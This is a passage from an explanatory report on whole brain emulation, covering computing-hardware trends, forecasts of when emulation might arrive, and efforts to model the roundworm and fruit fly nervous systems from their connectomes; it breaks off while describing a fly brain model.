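In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach Moravec's estimate of 10^14 between 2004 and 2008, and his own estimate of 10^17 between about 2015 and 2024. He was right about both. On the standard supercomputer benchmark, IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 in 2005 and Summit passed 10^17 in 2018. Frontier passed 10^18 in 2022, and El Capitan has since reached 1.74 × 10^18.

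AI companies now own more computing power than this. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 graphics processors that xAI assembled in 2024, could in theory do over 10^20 operations a second, and companies have built larger clusters since. The Colossus figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, while the supercomputer benchmark uses 64-bit. The survey's estimates assume that 16 bits are enough for a brain model.

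Most researchers can't use the world's biggest machine, so price matters too. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that a V100 graphics processor offered about 10^14 FLOP/s for around $10,000. A laboratory could therefore match Moravec's figure with one chip and Carlsmith's 10^15 with ten. The roadmap's more optimistic price trend implied that $1 million would buy 10^18 FLOP/s by 2019, but that sum bought only about 10^16 in V100s. The more cautious trend implied a date of 2042.

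### Memory and the links between chips

Bostrom expected processing speed to be a bigger obstacle than memory, because computers had long had about one byte of memory for each operation per second. That ratio has since fallen, to about a quarter of a byte in Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 and about 0.003 bytes in El Capitan. Between those two machines, processing speed grew about 42,400-fold and memory only 540-fold.

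The speed of moving data has also fallen behind processing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has improved about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has improved 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, these rates compound to about 59,000-fold for processing, 110-fold for memory bandwidth and 29-fold for the links.

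This problem is severe for brain models because they do little arithmetic on each piece of data. A Colossus chip can do about 10^15 operations a second but can read only about 3 × 10^12 bytes a second from its main memory, so it can do some 300 operations for each byte it reads. A synapse update might use only three operations on eight bytes, so the chip would spend well over 99% of its time waiting for data.

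This changes how much hardware a mouse brain emulation needs. The emulation's 1 to 2 terabytes of data would fit in the memory of four to seven Blackwell Ultra processors, which hold 288 gigabytes each. But to run in real time, a time-based program would have to read all of that data 10,000 times a second, which would take several thousand of Colossus's chips. An event-driven program avoids most of this reading.

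Splitting a model across many chips creates another delay. A neuron may connect to thousands of neurons on other chips, and its spikes have to cross the links between chips before those neurons can respond. Schons attributes the slow speed of one human-scale model, which ran at 1/120 of real time on 14,012 graphics processors, to these links. Better software may help, since computational neuroscientists have only recently begun learning to spread work across large clusters, which AI developers have spent a decade learning to do.

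An emulation that runs slower than real time can still be useful for research. Running out of memory is usually worse, because the model may not run at all, but it can sometimes be avoided. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synaptic strengths in a large simulation, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step. That works when a formula generates the wiring, but an emulation of a particular brain has to store the measured wiring.

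### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips are processors laid out somewhat like networks of neurons. They typically store synapses close to the circuits that use them and compute mostly when a spike arrives, so they move much less data to and from memory. IBM's TrueNorth chip held 1 million neurons and 256 million synapses in 2014. Hala Point, a system that Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories, holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses.

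Hala Point has sixteen times as many neurons as a mouse but, at the web edition's synapse density, only about 60% as many synapses. Matching a human brain would take about 75 such systems for neurons and over 3,000 for synapses.

In *Is Neuromorphic Computing Ready to Deliver on Its Promise to Advance Neuroscience?*, Sandia's Aimone describes running a fly connectome of 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses on Intel's Loihi 2 chips. He puts the speed-up for small connectomes at about 100 times. He also calls connectome-scale circuits intractable on conventional hardware. That seems too strong for the fly, since Schons says a modern laptop can comfortably run an insect-scale brain.

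The speed-up works best for simple neuron models. A Hodgkin–Huxley model is hard to make event-driven because its voltage changes continuously, even between spikes. If an emulation needs that much detail, neuromorphic chips will help more with the synapses than with the neurons. Aimone thinks neuroscientists still don't know how to get from a connectome to the brain's activity and computations, and faster chips don't provide that knowledge.

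### Which brains computers can already run

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest scaling their human estimates to other animals by the number of synapses. The table does this using about 6,200 synapses for the roundworm, 50 million for the fly, and the roadmap's figure of 0.1% of the human total for the mouse. For level 4, it uses the corrected figure of 10^19 FLOP/s. All the computing figures are the FLOP/s needed to run the model in real time.

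| Brain | Level 4: spiking neurons | Level 5: ion channels | Level 6: chemical concentrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 6 × 10^7 | 6 × 10^10 | 6 × 10^13 |
| Fruit fly | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^17 |
| Mouse | 10^16 | 10^19 | 10^22 |
| Human | 10^19 | 10^22 | 10^25 |

A single V100 has enough raw speed to emulate the worm at all three levels. It also has enough for the fly at level 4, but level 5 would take about five V100s, and level 6 takes a machine on the scale of the largest supercomputers. The human brain is within reach only at level 4, and even there memory traffic and the links between chips make real-time emulation doubtful.

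The mouse lies in between. Supercomputers have been fast enough at arithmetic for level 4 since about 2011, and the largest AI clusters are now fast enough for level 5, though moving the data would slow them down too. *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation*, from Neuroscience News, reports that researchers ran a biophysically detailed model of the mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku.

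Researchers can therefore test the strong version of the claim on the two smallest brains, the worm's and the fly's, with existing hardware. An ordinary personal computer of 1997 was fast enough to run a level 4 emulation of the worm, so the delay has been nearly thirty years. Sandberg and Bostrom judged in 2008 that modest computer clusters could already run compartment models of the fly's brain, sixteen years before researchers published its first complete wiring diagram.

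## Forecasts of brain emulation and how they have fared

Forecasts have mostly been accurate about when computers would become fast enough to run a brain, but less accurate about when researchers would understand the brain well enough to copy its methods. Some forecasts about understanding the brain are hard to judge.

### Bostrom's dates

Supercomputers reached both of Bostrom's estimates of the brain's computing power within the years he gave. His one small error about hardware was to report, in a postscript from 2000, that IBM's planned Blue Gene computer would exceed 10^15 operations a second around 2005. By October 2005 the machine had reached only about a quarter of that, which put it two or three years behind at the rate computers were improving.

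He could forecast hardware by extending a trend measured for decades, but he had no such trend for neuroscience. He guessed that researchers would know enough about the brain's principles by 2012, based on the field's progress over the previous fifteen years and the new instruments he expected.

If the test is emulation, 2012 was far too early. The roundworm was then still the only animal with a complete wiring diagram, and nobody had used that diagram to build a convincing emulation. The recordings needed to test such an emulation are still missing. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), nobody has recorded every neuron in an adult animal's brain, and the best attempt covered half of a worm's neurons for a few minutes. But this tests the strong version of the claim more than Bostrom's forecast, since he had said that his date did not require biologically realistic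 models.

2012 looks remarkably good as a forecast about AI. That year a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin at recognising objects in photographs, which persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. AlexNet had about 650,000 artificial neurons, and its builders trained it on two graphics cards made for video games.

However, AlexNet learned by backpropagation, which Bostrom had expected to work only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. Its builders made the method work using more computing power and over a million labelled photographs. Bostrom had forecast that neuroscientists would have worked out the brain's learning rules by then, but they had not. He deserves some credit for expecting large brain-like networks to become powerful once the hardware was available, but a single guess can easily match the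 right year by luck.

Bostrom was less confident than his dates suggest. He noted in 2005 that hardware had passed Moravec's estimate without a dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he explained that he had only set out the case for early superintelligence, and that he gave it less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil gave two estimates of the computing power required in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) gives his arithmetic. He estimated that the brain performs 10^16 synaptic transactions a second and that modelling each one takes about 1,000 calculations, so an emulation would need 10^19 calculations a second. He thought 10^16 calculations a second would be enough to match what every brain region does without modelling all of the region's parts.

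Ray Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 10^16 operations a second by about 2010, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He also expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by around 2020, which was much too optimistic. At the graphics processor prices that Carlsmith quoted that year, the necessary hardware cost about $1 million. The largest AI clusters can now, in theory, reach the higher threshold of 10^19.

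Kurzweil predicted in his book that effective software models of human intelligence would exist by the mid-2020s. In his 2010 reply to Myers, he said that scientists would understand the brain's basic principles of operation by 2030. The mid-2020s have passed, and large language models now do many things that only people could do in 2005. But Schons points out that their architecture differs from the brain's, so nobody produced them by reverse-engineering brain regions.

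The 2030 date has not passed yet, but it looks too early. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024 about how the brain stores long-term memories. About 70% of those who answered agreed that memories lie mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses. But respondents did not agree on which physical features someone would have to measure to read out a memory.

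In a 2009 lecture, Henry Markram, the founder of the Blue Brain Project, promised a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. That deadline passed without one. Experts who took part in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) cited the field's track record as a reason to expect no emulation soon, and one of them gave a branch of the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European programme, as an example.

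### Sandberg's model

A forecaster who is unsure of a date can give a range of possibilities instead of one guess. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, did this for the human brain. His program chose random values for each uncertain quantity, calculated when emulation would arrive, and repeated the process 100,000 times. In each run, the arrival date was the latest of three dates:

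T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

The program found the three dates as follows:

- **Hardware.** It chose a level of detail, usually close to the roadmap's levels for detailed electrophysiology, and looked up the computing power that level needs. It chose a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with small budgets as likely as large ones on a logarithmic scale. It then chose a future for computing prices by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random resampling of historical data. T_hardware is the first year in which the budget buys enough computing power to run one emulation in real time.
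- **Scanning.** It chose a year within the next thirty for serious research to begin. To this it added a delay drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10, dropping the minus sign from any negative result.
- **Neuroscience.** It started from the same year and added a delay with a standard deviation of 30 years. This is the time researchers need to learn how to turn a scan into a working model.

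The main version of the model gives a 50% chance of emulation by 2064, if it ever arrives, and a 2.4% chance before 2040. Sandberg repeated the forecast with an older set of hardware data from the economist William Nordhaus, and then with the original data and a simple exponential curve.

| Hardware assumption | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by | Hardware last | Scanning last | Neuroscience last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
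| Main data, S-shaped curve | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 56% | 8% | 35% |
| Nordhaus data, S-shaped curve | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Main data, exponential curve | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | Usually | Rarely | Rarely |

The dates exclude runs in which hardware never became good enough. These were 20% of runs with the main data and 51% with the Nordhaus data. If they count as failures, the chance of emulation by 2064 in the main version falls to about 40%.

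Switching to the other hardware dataset moves the median by only five years, but it changes the most common final obstacle from hardware to neuroscience. Using the exponential curve moves the median by half a century, because that curve follows the long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000, so computing improves more slowly.

In *Computing cost floor soon*, Robin Hanson criticised the first version of the model, which used the Nordhaus data. Its S-shaped curve makes computing costs level off for good by about 2040, and project budgets in the model never grow. Hanson found this very implausible because it would leave artificial computing permanently more expensive than brains made of "floppy proteins". He is probably right that the model overstates the chance that hardware never becomes good enough.

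The model also omits some possible causes of delay, including the cost of energy, although some of its emulations would use more electricity than the whole world now produces. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) lists a simulated body and environment as a fourth necessary technology. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, argues that most emulation forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies required, and that slow progress in one of the others could delay the whole project. Adding a date for another technology to the formula would either make the maximum later or leave it unchanged.

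### The neuroscience guess

Sandberg chose the 30-year spread in the neuroscience delay by judgment rather than from data, and he described the model's inputs as "the author's own guesses". The 2064 median therefore depends largely on one researcher's estimates. He considered the neuroscience delay the hardest part to estimate. Forecasters normally look at how long similar projects took, but he thought they would not know which projects were similar until much of the work was done. He also assumed that the problem has a solution.

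The model therefore cannot settle whether software will follow hardware quickly. Someone who believes it will can enter a short neuroscience delay and get a date soon after the hardware is ready, while a sceptic can enter a delay of a century and get a much later date, and both would be using the model correctly.

The model can still show what a set of guesses implies. Suppose computing power had already been unlimited in 2014. The arrival date would then depend only on when research starts and on the longer of the other two delays:

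T = T_start + max(scanning delay, neuroscience delay)

This approximation assumes that research is equally likely to start in any year from 2014 to 2044 and that the neuroscience delay, like the scanning delay, is centred on 10 years. The median arrival date is then about 2054, with quartiles of roughly 2043 and 2068. Removing the hardware problem entirely brings the median forward by only ten years and still leaves a wait of forty years.

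Much of that wait comes from the uncertain start date. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health launched a programme to map part of a mouse brain and prepare for mapping the rest. If that counts as the start of serious research, the same calculation gives a median of about 2047, a wait of about 24 years, and in a quarter of cases the wait is longer than 36 years. Sandberg was fairly optimistic about neuroscience, but even his guesses imply decades of work that faster computers would not remove.

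Today's largest clusters cannot run a human brain in real time at the level of detail the model usually assumes. The hardware for a worm or a fly is already available, so the formula for those animals depends only on the dates for scanning and neuroscience.

### How many copies the first project could run

Sandberg also calculated the overshoot, the number of emulations that $1 million of computing could run when the first emulation works. He chose $1 million because an emulation at about that price would begin to compete with a human worker.

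If hardware arrives last, the first project has just enough money for one emulation. Each $1 million then pays for a thousandth of an emulation in a $1 billion project and one emulation in a $1 million project. The overshoot in these runs therefore always lies between 0.001 and 1.

If scanning or neuroscience arrives last, there is a hardware overhang, which can be enormous. The most typical runs stayed below 1,000 copies, but the top quarter reached several billion and the top tenth reached 10^16. The largest values came from runs where the brain was unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough came late. They depend on computing prices falling for many more decades, and Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take them.

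The last obstacle also affects how much warning people get. If it is hardware, emulations of small animals should work well before anyone can afford a human one. If it is neuroscience, success could come suddenly after a long period in which the field seemed to make little progress. A lack of visible progress would then be weak evidence that emulation is far away.

### Current forecasts

The most detailed recent forecast comes from Schons, who led the 2025 survey of the field. He thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a larval fish's, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. He calls these timelines optimistic and allows ten extra years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, which could put human emulation near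 2100.

His dates depend on new funding, probably about $100 million for the small brains and tens of billions of dollars for the first human brain. He expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals. Copying a particular person's memories and personality would come later, if it is possible at all.

Schons does not expect faster computers to change these dates much. A single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as a roundworm has, yet there is still no good worm model, which he blames mainly on missing data. He expects AI to speed up some steps a great deal, but many others involve handling tissue, and chemistry limits their speed.

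The neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues were much more pessimistic. For each species, they gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that an emulation would exist. The table compares their median answers with the other forecasts.

| Forecast | Small brain | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons (2026) | About 2029–2034 (fly or larval fish) | 2030s | Late 2040s |
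| Sandberg (2014), main version | – | – | 2064 |
| Metaculus (October 2025) | – | – | 2073 |
| Neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 | 2045 (worm) | 2065 | 2125 |
| Their 10% and 90% years | 2035 and 2055 | 2045 and 2095 | 2075 and 2200 |

Schons and the neuroscientists differ partly because they used different standards. The survey asked about an emulation whose behaviour nobody could distinguish from the original brain's, which is more demanding than a generic model. The survey's figures are also imprecise. Only 7% of the invited conference attendees and 12% of the invited memory specialists responded, and they had to choose from a short list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125.

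Even so, few respondents can have believed that computing power was the main obstacle to emulating the worm. A personal computer could run a spiking model of its brain in 1997, and the typical respondent expected a successful emulation almost fifty years later.

The two forecasts for small brains will be tested first. Schons thinks a fly or fish emulation could exist by about 2034, while the typical neuroscientist saw only a 10% chance of a worm emulation by 2035. Both could be right, because Schons considers the worm unusually hard to record. Its head swings quickly as it crawls, and its body bends into shapes that current tracking programs cannot follow.

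*When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) is an open question on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make and update forecasts. In October 2025, the estimate from 173 forecasters was November 2073. On related questions, forecasters gave a 1% chance that emulation will be the first route to human-level AI and expected an hour of the first human emulation to cost about $7,600. That is far more than almost anyone earns in an hour, so they don't seem to expect a large overshoot.

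If human-level AI comes first, it might do much of the remaining research. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, accepts Schons's dates for a world without such AI, then estimates how long emulation would take with it. Its author expects advanced AI to remove the proofreading problem and design better experiments, but not to speed up the maturing of laboratory neurons, which takes one to three months per batch. The memo allows 3 to 12 months to learn how neurons respond and change over time, 2 to 4 months to test the method on mice, and 2 to 4 months to scan a human brain. These steps mostly have to happen in order, so together they would take 7 to 20 months even if the AI did all the thinking.

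## The roundworm: a complete wiring diagram since 1986

The roundworm *C. elegans* is the clearest test of the strong version of the claim. Its wiring diagram and computers powerful enough to simulate its 302 neurons have both been available for decades, but nobody has built a model that behaves like the whole animal.

John White and his colleagues spent about fifteen years making the map and published it in 1986. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, White's team first tried to trace the neurons with a computer that had 64 kilobytes of memory, but it wasn't powerful enough, so they went back to marking printed micrographs with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Later teams with specialised software traced neurons orders of magnitude faster. This supports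 the moderate version of the claim, since cheaper computing did speed up the mapping.

The 1986 map combines parts of five worms. This matters more than biologists once thought, because up to 40 or 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

### From the first models to OpenWorm

Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös published a model of the worm's crawling in 1991. According to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, teams in Oregon and Japan announced more ambitious models later that decade, but neither project got going. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University released a model of the worm's motor circuits. The group knew which neurons connected but not the electrical properties of the cells and connections, so it used machine learning to find values for those properties that made the virtual worm react to a poke on the head as a real one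 does. The virtual worm did little else, and its reaction is weak evidence that the values were right, since the group had chosen them to produce that reaction.

OpenWorm grew out of a New Year's resolution that the engineer Giovanni Idili posted on Twitter in 2010. He and Stephen Larson, a neuroscience student, had a team by early 2011. Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *OpenWorm*, give its aim as the first detailed biophysical simulation of the worm, with all the code open to anyone. Two programs do most of the work:

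- c302 builds the network of neurons, using anything from integrate-and-fire models to cells with many compartments, and calculates how strongly they activate each muscle.
- Sibernetic turns the muscle activity into forces on a simulated body in fluid or gel, then calculates how the body moves.

The team compares the resulting movement with videos of real worms. By 2018 the virtual worm could perform basic locomotion, but the modellers had set the neurons' starting activity by hand. Signals passed only from the neurons to the body, so the worm could not sense its posture or surroundings. Its movement therefore showed that the body model worked, but gave much less evidence about whether the wiring could produce crawling.

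OpenWorm stalled for lack of measurements. Patch-clamp recordings, which measure a cell's electrical currents through a fine glass electrode, existed for only a small minority of the worm's ion channels. The team had to estimate how the others behaved from similar channels in other species. *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023) praises the project but concludes that "Data was the limiting factor all along." That seems right, because by 2018 OpenWorm already had a working simulator, a virtual body, a database and automated tests.

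David Dalrymple, a researcher at MIT, tried to collect the missing data through a project called Nemaload. He planned to use optogenetics, a technique for controlling neurons with light, to disturb living worms' brains thousands of times and record the effects. In 2011 he wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. Asterisk reports that he abandoned the project in 2012.

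### What the map leaves out

Most of the worm's neurons probably don't fire spikes. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, and their output follows it, which neuroscientists call graded signalling. A modeller can represent this with little computation by keeping the leak in the integrate-and-fire equation and removing the spike rule. Adding the ion channels that give each cell its own response raises the requirement to about 6 × 10^10 FLOP/s by Sandberg and Bostrom's method. A personal computer of 1997 could not do that, but a good graphics card of about 2007 could, so by this stricter standard the hardware has been cheap for about twenty years instead of nearly thirty. Because graded signals change slowly, researchers can record them with slower instruments.

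The map also doesn't show how strong each synapse is, or whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell. Knowing which chemicals a neuron releases helps, but many neurons send both kinds of signal to the same partner. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the neuron AFD, which has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate but in practice excites it, because AFD also releases neuropeptides. Patch clamping could settle such cases directly, but researchers can record from only about three neurons at once this way.

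Neuropeptides cause a further problem because they can drift through tissue to cells with no synapse from the sender. The worm makes more than 300 of them, and biologists have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm included neuropeptides as of 2025.

Recordings of the living brain could help fill these gaps, but they are incomplete too. The usual method is calcium imaging, in which engineered proteins glow when calcium enters an active neuron. In *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (2023), Atanas, Kim and colleagues recorded about 150 head neurons, half the nervous system, in each of some 60 freely moving worms. Each recording lasted 16 minutes, with fewer than two images a second. They found that some neurons change what they encode when the worm's state changes, so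 a model fitted in one state may fail in another.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Randi and colleagues directly measured how the neurons affect each other. They bred worms in which every neuron had both a light-activated protein and a calcium sensor. They then immobilised each worm, stimulated a single neuron with light for up to half a second, and recorded how the others responded. They repeated this every 30 seconds with a different neuron, for up to 40 minutes.

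Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to count as functionally connected to the first. The true number is probably higher because the statistical test was strict. A functional connection can be indirect, with the signal passing through other neurons on the way.

The team then built a model from the wiring diagram. They based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses and used gene expression to estimate whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. They stimulated the model's neurons in the same way as the worms'. Pairs with strong predicted responses tended to have larger responses in the worms. Across all pairs, though, the model's R² was below zero. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and a negative value means the predictions were worse than guessing the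 average response every time.

The researchers then fitted the strengths and signs of the wiring diagram's connections to the measurements, without allowing any new connections. The match improved but was still poor. It was also better but still poor in 18 mutant worms that could not release neuropeptides normally, so neither change fully explains the mismatch.

The experiments on mutants did confirm that signalling outside the wiring matters. In 53 pairs of neurons, the team found a functional connection in normal worms and evidence that it was absent in the mutants, so these neurons may communicate entirely without synapses. A neuron called RID has few and weak outgoing synapses, yet many neurons responded when the team stimulated it. The model predicted no response from three of the neuron types that responded, and in the mutants their responses shrank or disappeared.

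This is the best evidence that the worm's connectome is not enough to predict its brain activity, but it has limits. The worms could not move during the experiment, so there was no behaviour to predict. The engineered strain was also unhealthy, crawling at 0.02 millimetres a second instead of the normal 0.15. Some of the mismatch may come from the model's assumptions about timing and how neurons respond. However, many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse showed no functional connection, and that comparison doesn't depend on the model. The measured responses also predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than the wiring did.

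*Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity*, a 2025 paper, describes another difficulty. A worm can learn within a minute, so a map averaged over many trials misses changes that affect its behaviour.

### BAAIWorm

In 2024 Zhao and colleagues published BAAIWorm, which gave the virtual worm the feedback that OpenWorm lacked. Its neurons move a body with 96 muscles, the body moves through a virtual environment, and what the worm senses there affects the neurons in turn. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how the team fitted it:

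1. They modelled 136 neurons in fine compartments, with 14 types of ion channel.
2. They checked five of these neurons against patch-clamp recordings and set the parameters of the others according to their functional group.
3. They adjusted the synapses until the correlations between the model's neurons resembled those in calcium recordings.

The resulting worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical in real time. When the team removed its synapses or gap junctions, it could no longer move forward properly.

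BAAIWorm is a clear advance on OpenWorm, but its fit to the recordings is loose. The mean squared error was 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Many different sets of synapses could also produce the same correlations. Removing synapses showed that the model depends on them, but only the same experiment in living worms could show whether they play the same role in the animal. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a digital twin of the nervous system. The model also has fewer than half of the worm's neurons, too few for a minimal brain emulation.

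### A plan to measure everything

Haspel and colleagues propose to measure how every neuron's output depends on its inputs and on the state of the animal. A network of tiny channels would place ten paralysed worms at a time under a microscope. Each neuron would have a 1 in 150 chance of carrying a light-activated protein, so a flash of light would activate about two random neurons in each worm. Software would identify the neurons by their colours and record the responses. Researchers would use these recordings to derive an equation for each neuron, then connect the equations to a simulated body.

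Their standard for success is that a group of perhaps 1,000 virtual worms, each slightly different, should respond to any stimulation as a group of real worms would. The virtual worms should crawl, feed, defecate, lay eggs and, if male, mate. The standard leaves out learning, because learning takes longer than the recordings last.

They estimate that one automated setup could test 50,000 worms a year, which they consider clearly enough to cover all of the roughly 90,000 pairs of neurons. That looks optimistic. If each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of carrying the protein, both neurons in a given pair would carry it in only about two worms a year. Randi and colleagues found that responses varied a lot between trials and animals, so two worms per pair is very few. Running several setups in parallel would help, but even more setups would be needed if three or more neurons often interact in ways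 that testing pairs doesn't reveal.

The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* argues for mapping the molecules and wiring of the same worms after the recordings. Existing datasets are hard to combine because they come from different animals.

### Work since 2024

Researchers have meanwhile tried to get more from existing data. Simeon and colleagues (2024) pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained neural networks to predict the next moment of activity. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the predictions stayed accurate for up to about 20 seconds. With the network that improved fastest, each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of 1.57. At that rate, predicting two minutes would take about 30 times as much data, or some 8,400 worms. These simulations don't model the worm's senses or behaviour, but they give a rare estimate of how much more data one kind of model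 would need.

*A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) simulates a small group of neurons that help control movement, using the connectome for its structure and brain imaging and electrical recordings for its physiological parameters. The model switches between forward and reverse activity in the same irregular way as a real worm when given realistic input from over a hundred other neurons. The journal version, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, also stimulates the model neurons one by one and compares the results with those of Randi and colleagues. This is a better test than matching correlations, but it covers only one circuit.

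Other projects aim for more behaviour. *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* combines the complete connectome with models of the muscles and body. Given suitable stimuli, its virtual worm crawls forwards and backwards, turns, and avoids obstacles or threats. *The roles of feedback loops in the Caenorhabditis elegans rhythmic forward locomotion* (2025) uses an evolutionary search to set the unknown parameters of a simulated crawling worm. The Hiroshima group also searched for its model's missing values, about twenty years earlier and on much slower computers.

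Some of the remaining work is ordinary software development. *CeDNe*, a 2025 paper, names the lack of a tool for combining the worm's wiring, molecular and activity data as one limit on progress, and presents a program that does this. A few good programmers could build such tools much faster than anyone could record thousands of worms.

### Did anyone really try?

Good evidence suggests that a shortage of effort contributed to the long delay in emulating the worm. OpenWorm was a scattered group of academics, and Dalrymple gave up after about a year. In 2021 Larson called for an institute dedicated to the worm, but none existed by 2025. Zanichelli and colleagues say that grants tend to support narrow questions and that no single laboratory has all the necessary skills. Meanwhile, the European Union committed about 1 billion euros to the Human Brain Project, though the human brain has nearly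 300 million times as many neurons as the worm.

But lack of effort can't explain the whole delay. Many laboratories study the worm, and for a long time none had the right instruments. Researchers first used optogenetics in worms in 2005, much better calcium sensors arrived between 2013 and 2015, and the colour-coded strain that lets researchers identify each neuron dates from 2021. A well-funded project in 1995 would have had to invent all of these first. Neglect explains the past few years much better, because the tools now exist and nobody has used them at anything like the scale Haspel and colleagues propose.

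The worm may also be unusually hard to emulate for its size. Spikes are easier to model than the worm's graded signals in one respect, since only their timing matters. Randi and colleagues suggest that neuropeptides might act more slowly, more weakly or over a smaller part of the brain in larger animals, because they spread by diffusion. So the worm's long delay doesn't prove that every larger brain will take even longer.

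Even if neglect explained everything, the strong version of the claim would still fail, because the worm's software depends on tens of thousands of experiments on living animals that nobody has paid for. A human emulation would probably attract far more money, but it would still need measurements, and the methods used on the worm don't transfer easily. According to Asterisk, current microscopes can record living brain tissue to a depth of about 750 microns, which is enough for a worm, a fly or a larval fish but not for a mouse or a person.

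## The fruit fly: models built on a complete connectome

The fruit fly provides the best evidence that brain software can arrive quickly. In October 2024, a single issue of *Nature* included both the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain and a working model built on it. The software came soon after the wiring data, but computers had been fast enough to run such a model since at least 2008.

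Some of the software came before the data. *Neurokernel*, a 2016 paper, presents a platform for emulating the whole fly brain, developed before anyone had a complete wiring diagram to run on it. Three years later, *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* described a network of 20,089 spiking neurons. Its builders had a large database of neuron images but no map of the synapses, so their program predicted which neurons connect.

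### Three maps in five years

*A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that Google and its collaborators released a checked map of half a female fly's brain in 2020. By then, FlyWire, a consortium of biologists, computer scientists and volunteers, was correcting an automatic reconstruction of a whole female brain. It published the result in October 2024.

The newest of the three maps covers a male fly's brain and ventral nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord. The first public version came out on 5 October 2025 (HHMI Janelia, *Release notes*, 2025). The map drew little public attention until September 2026, when Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* in the journal *Cell*.

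| Map | First published | Neurons | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of a female brain | 2020 | 25,000 | 21 million |
| Whole female brain (FlyWire) | October 2024 | 139,255 | Over 50 million |
| Male brain and nerve cord | October 2025 | Over 166,000 | 125 million |

In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) puts the proofreading for the first version of the FlyWire map at 33 person-years. The male map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

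### A brain model with one adjustable number

The model in the same issue of *Nature* was the work of Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), who describe it in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. Several of the people who made the FlyWire map were co-authors, so the modellers could start before the map was published. The recipe is short:

1. Give each of 127,400 neurons the same leaky integrate-and-fire equation, with the same resting voltage (−52 millivolts), threshold (−45 millivolts) and timings. These values come from earlier experiments and models.
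2. Count the synapses from each neuron to each of its partners in the FlyWire map.
3. Decide whether each neuron excites or inhibits. Another program had already predicted from the microscope images which chemical each synapse releases. If more than half of a neuron's output sites seem to release GABA or glutamate, it inhibits all its partners. Otherwise it excites them all.
4. Multiply each synapse count by a constant, W, which is the same for the whole brain.

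The weight of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is therefore

w = ± (number of synapses from j to i) × W

When neuron j fires, the program waits 1.8 milliseconds and adds w to the input g of neuron i. The input then fades while pulling on the voltage v:

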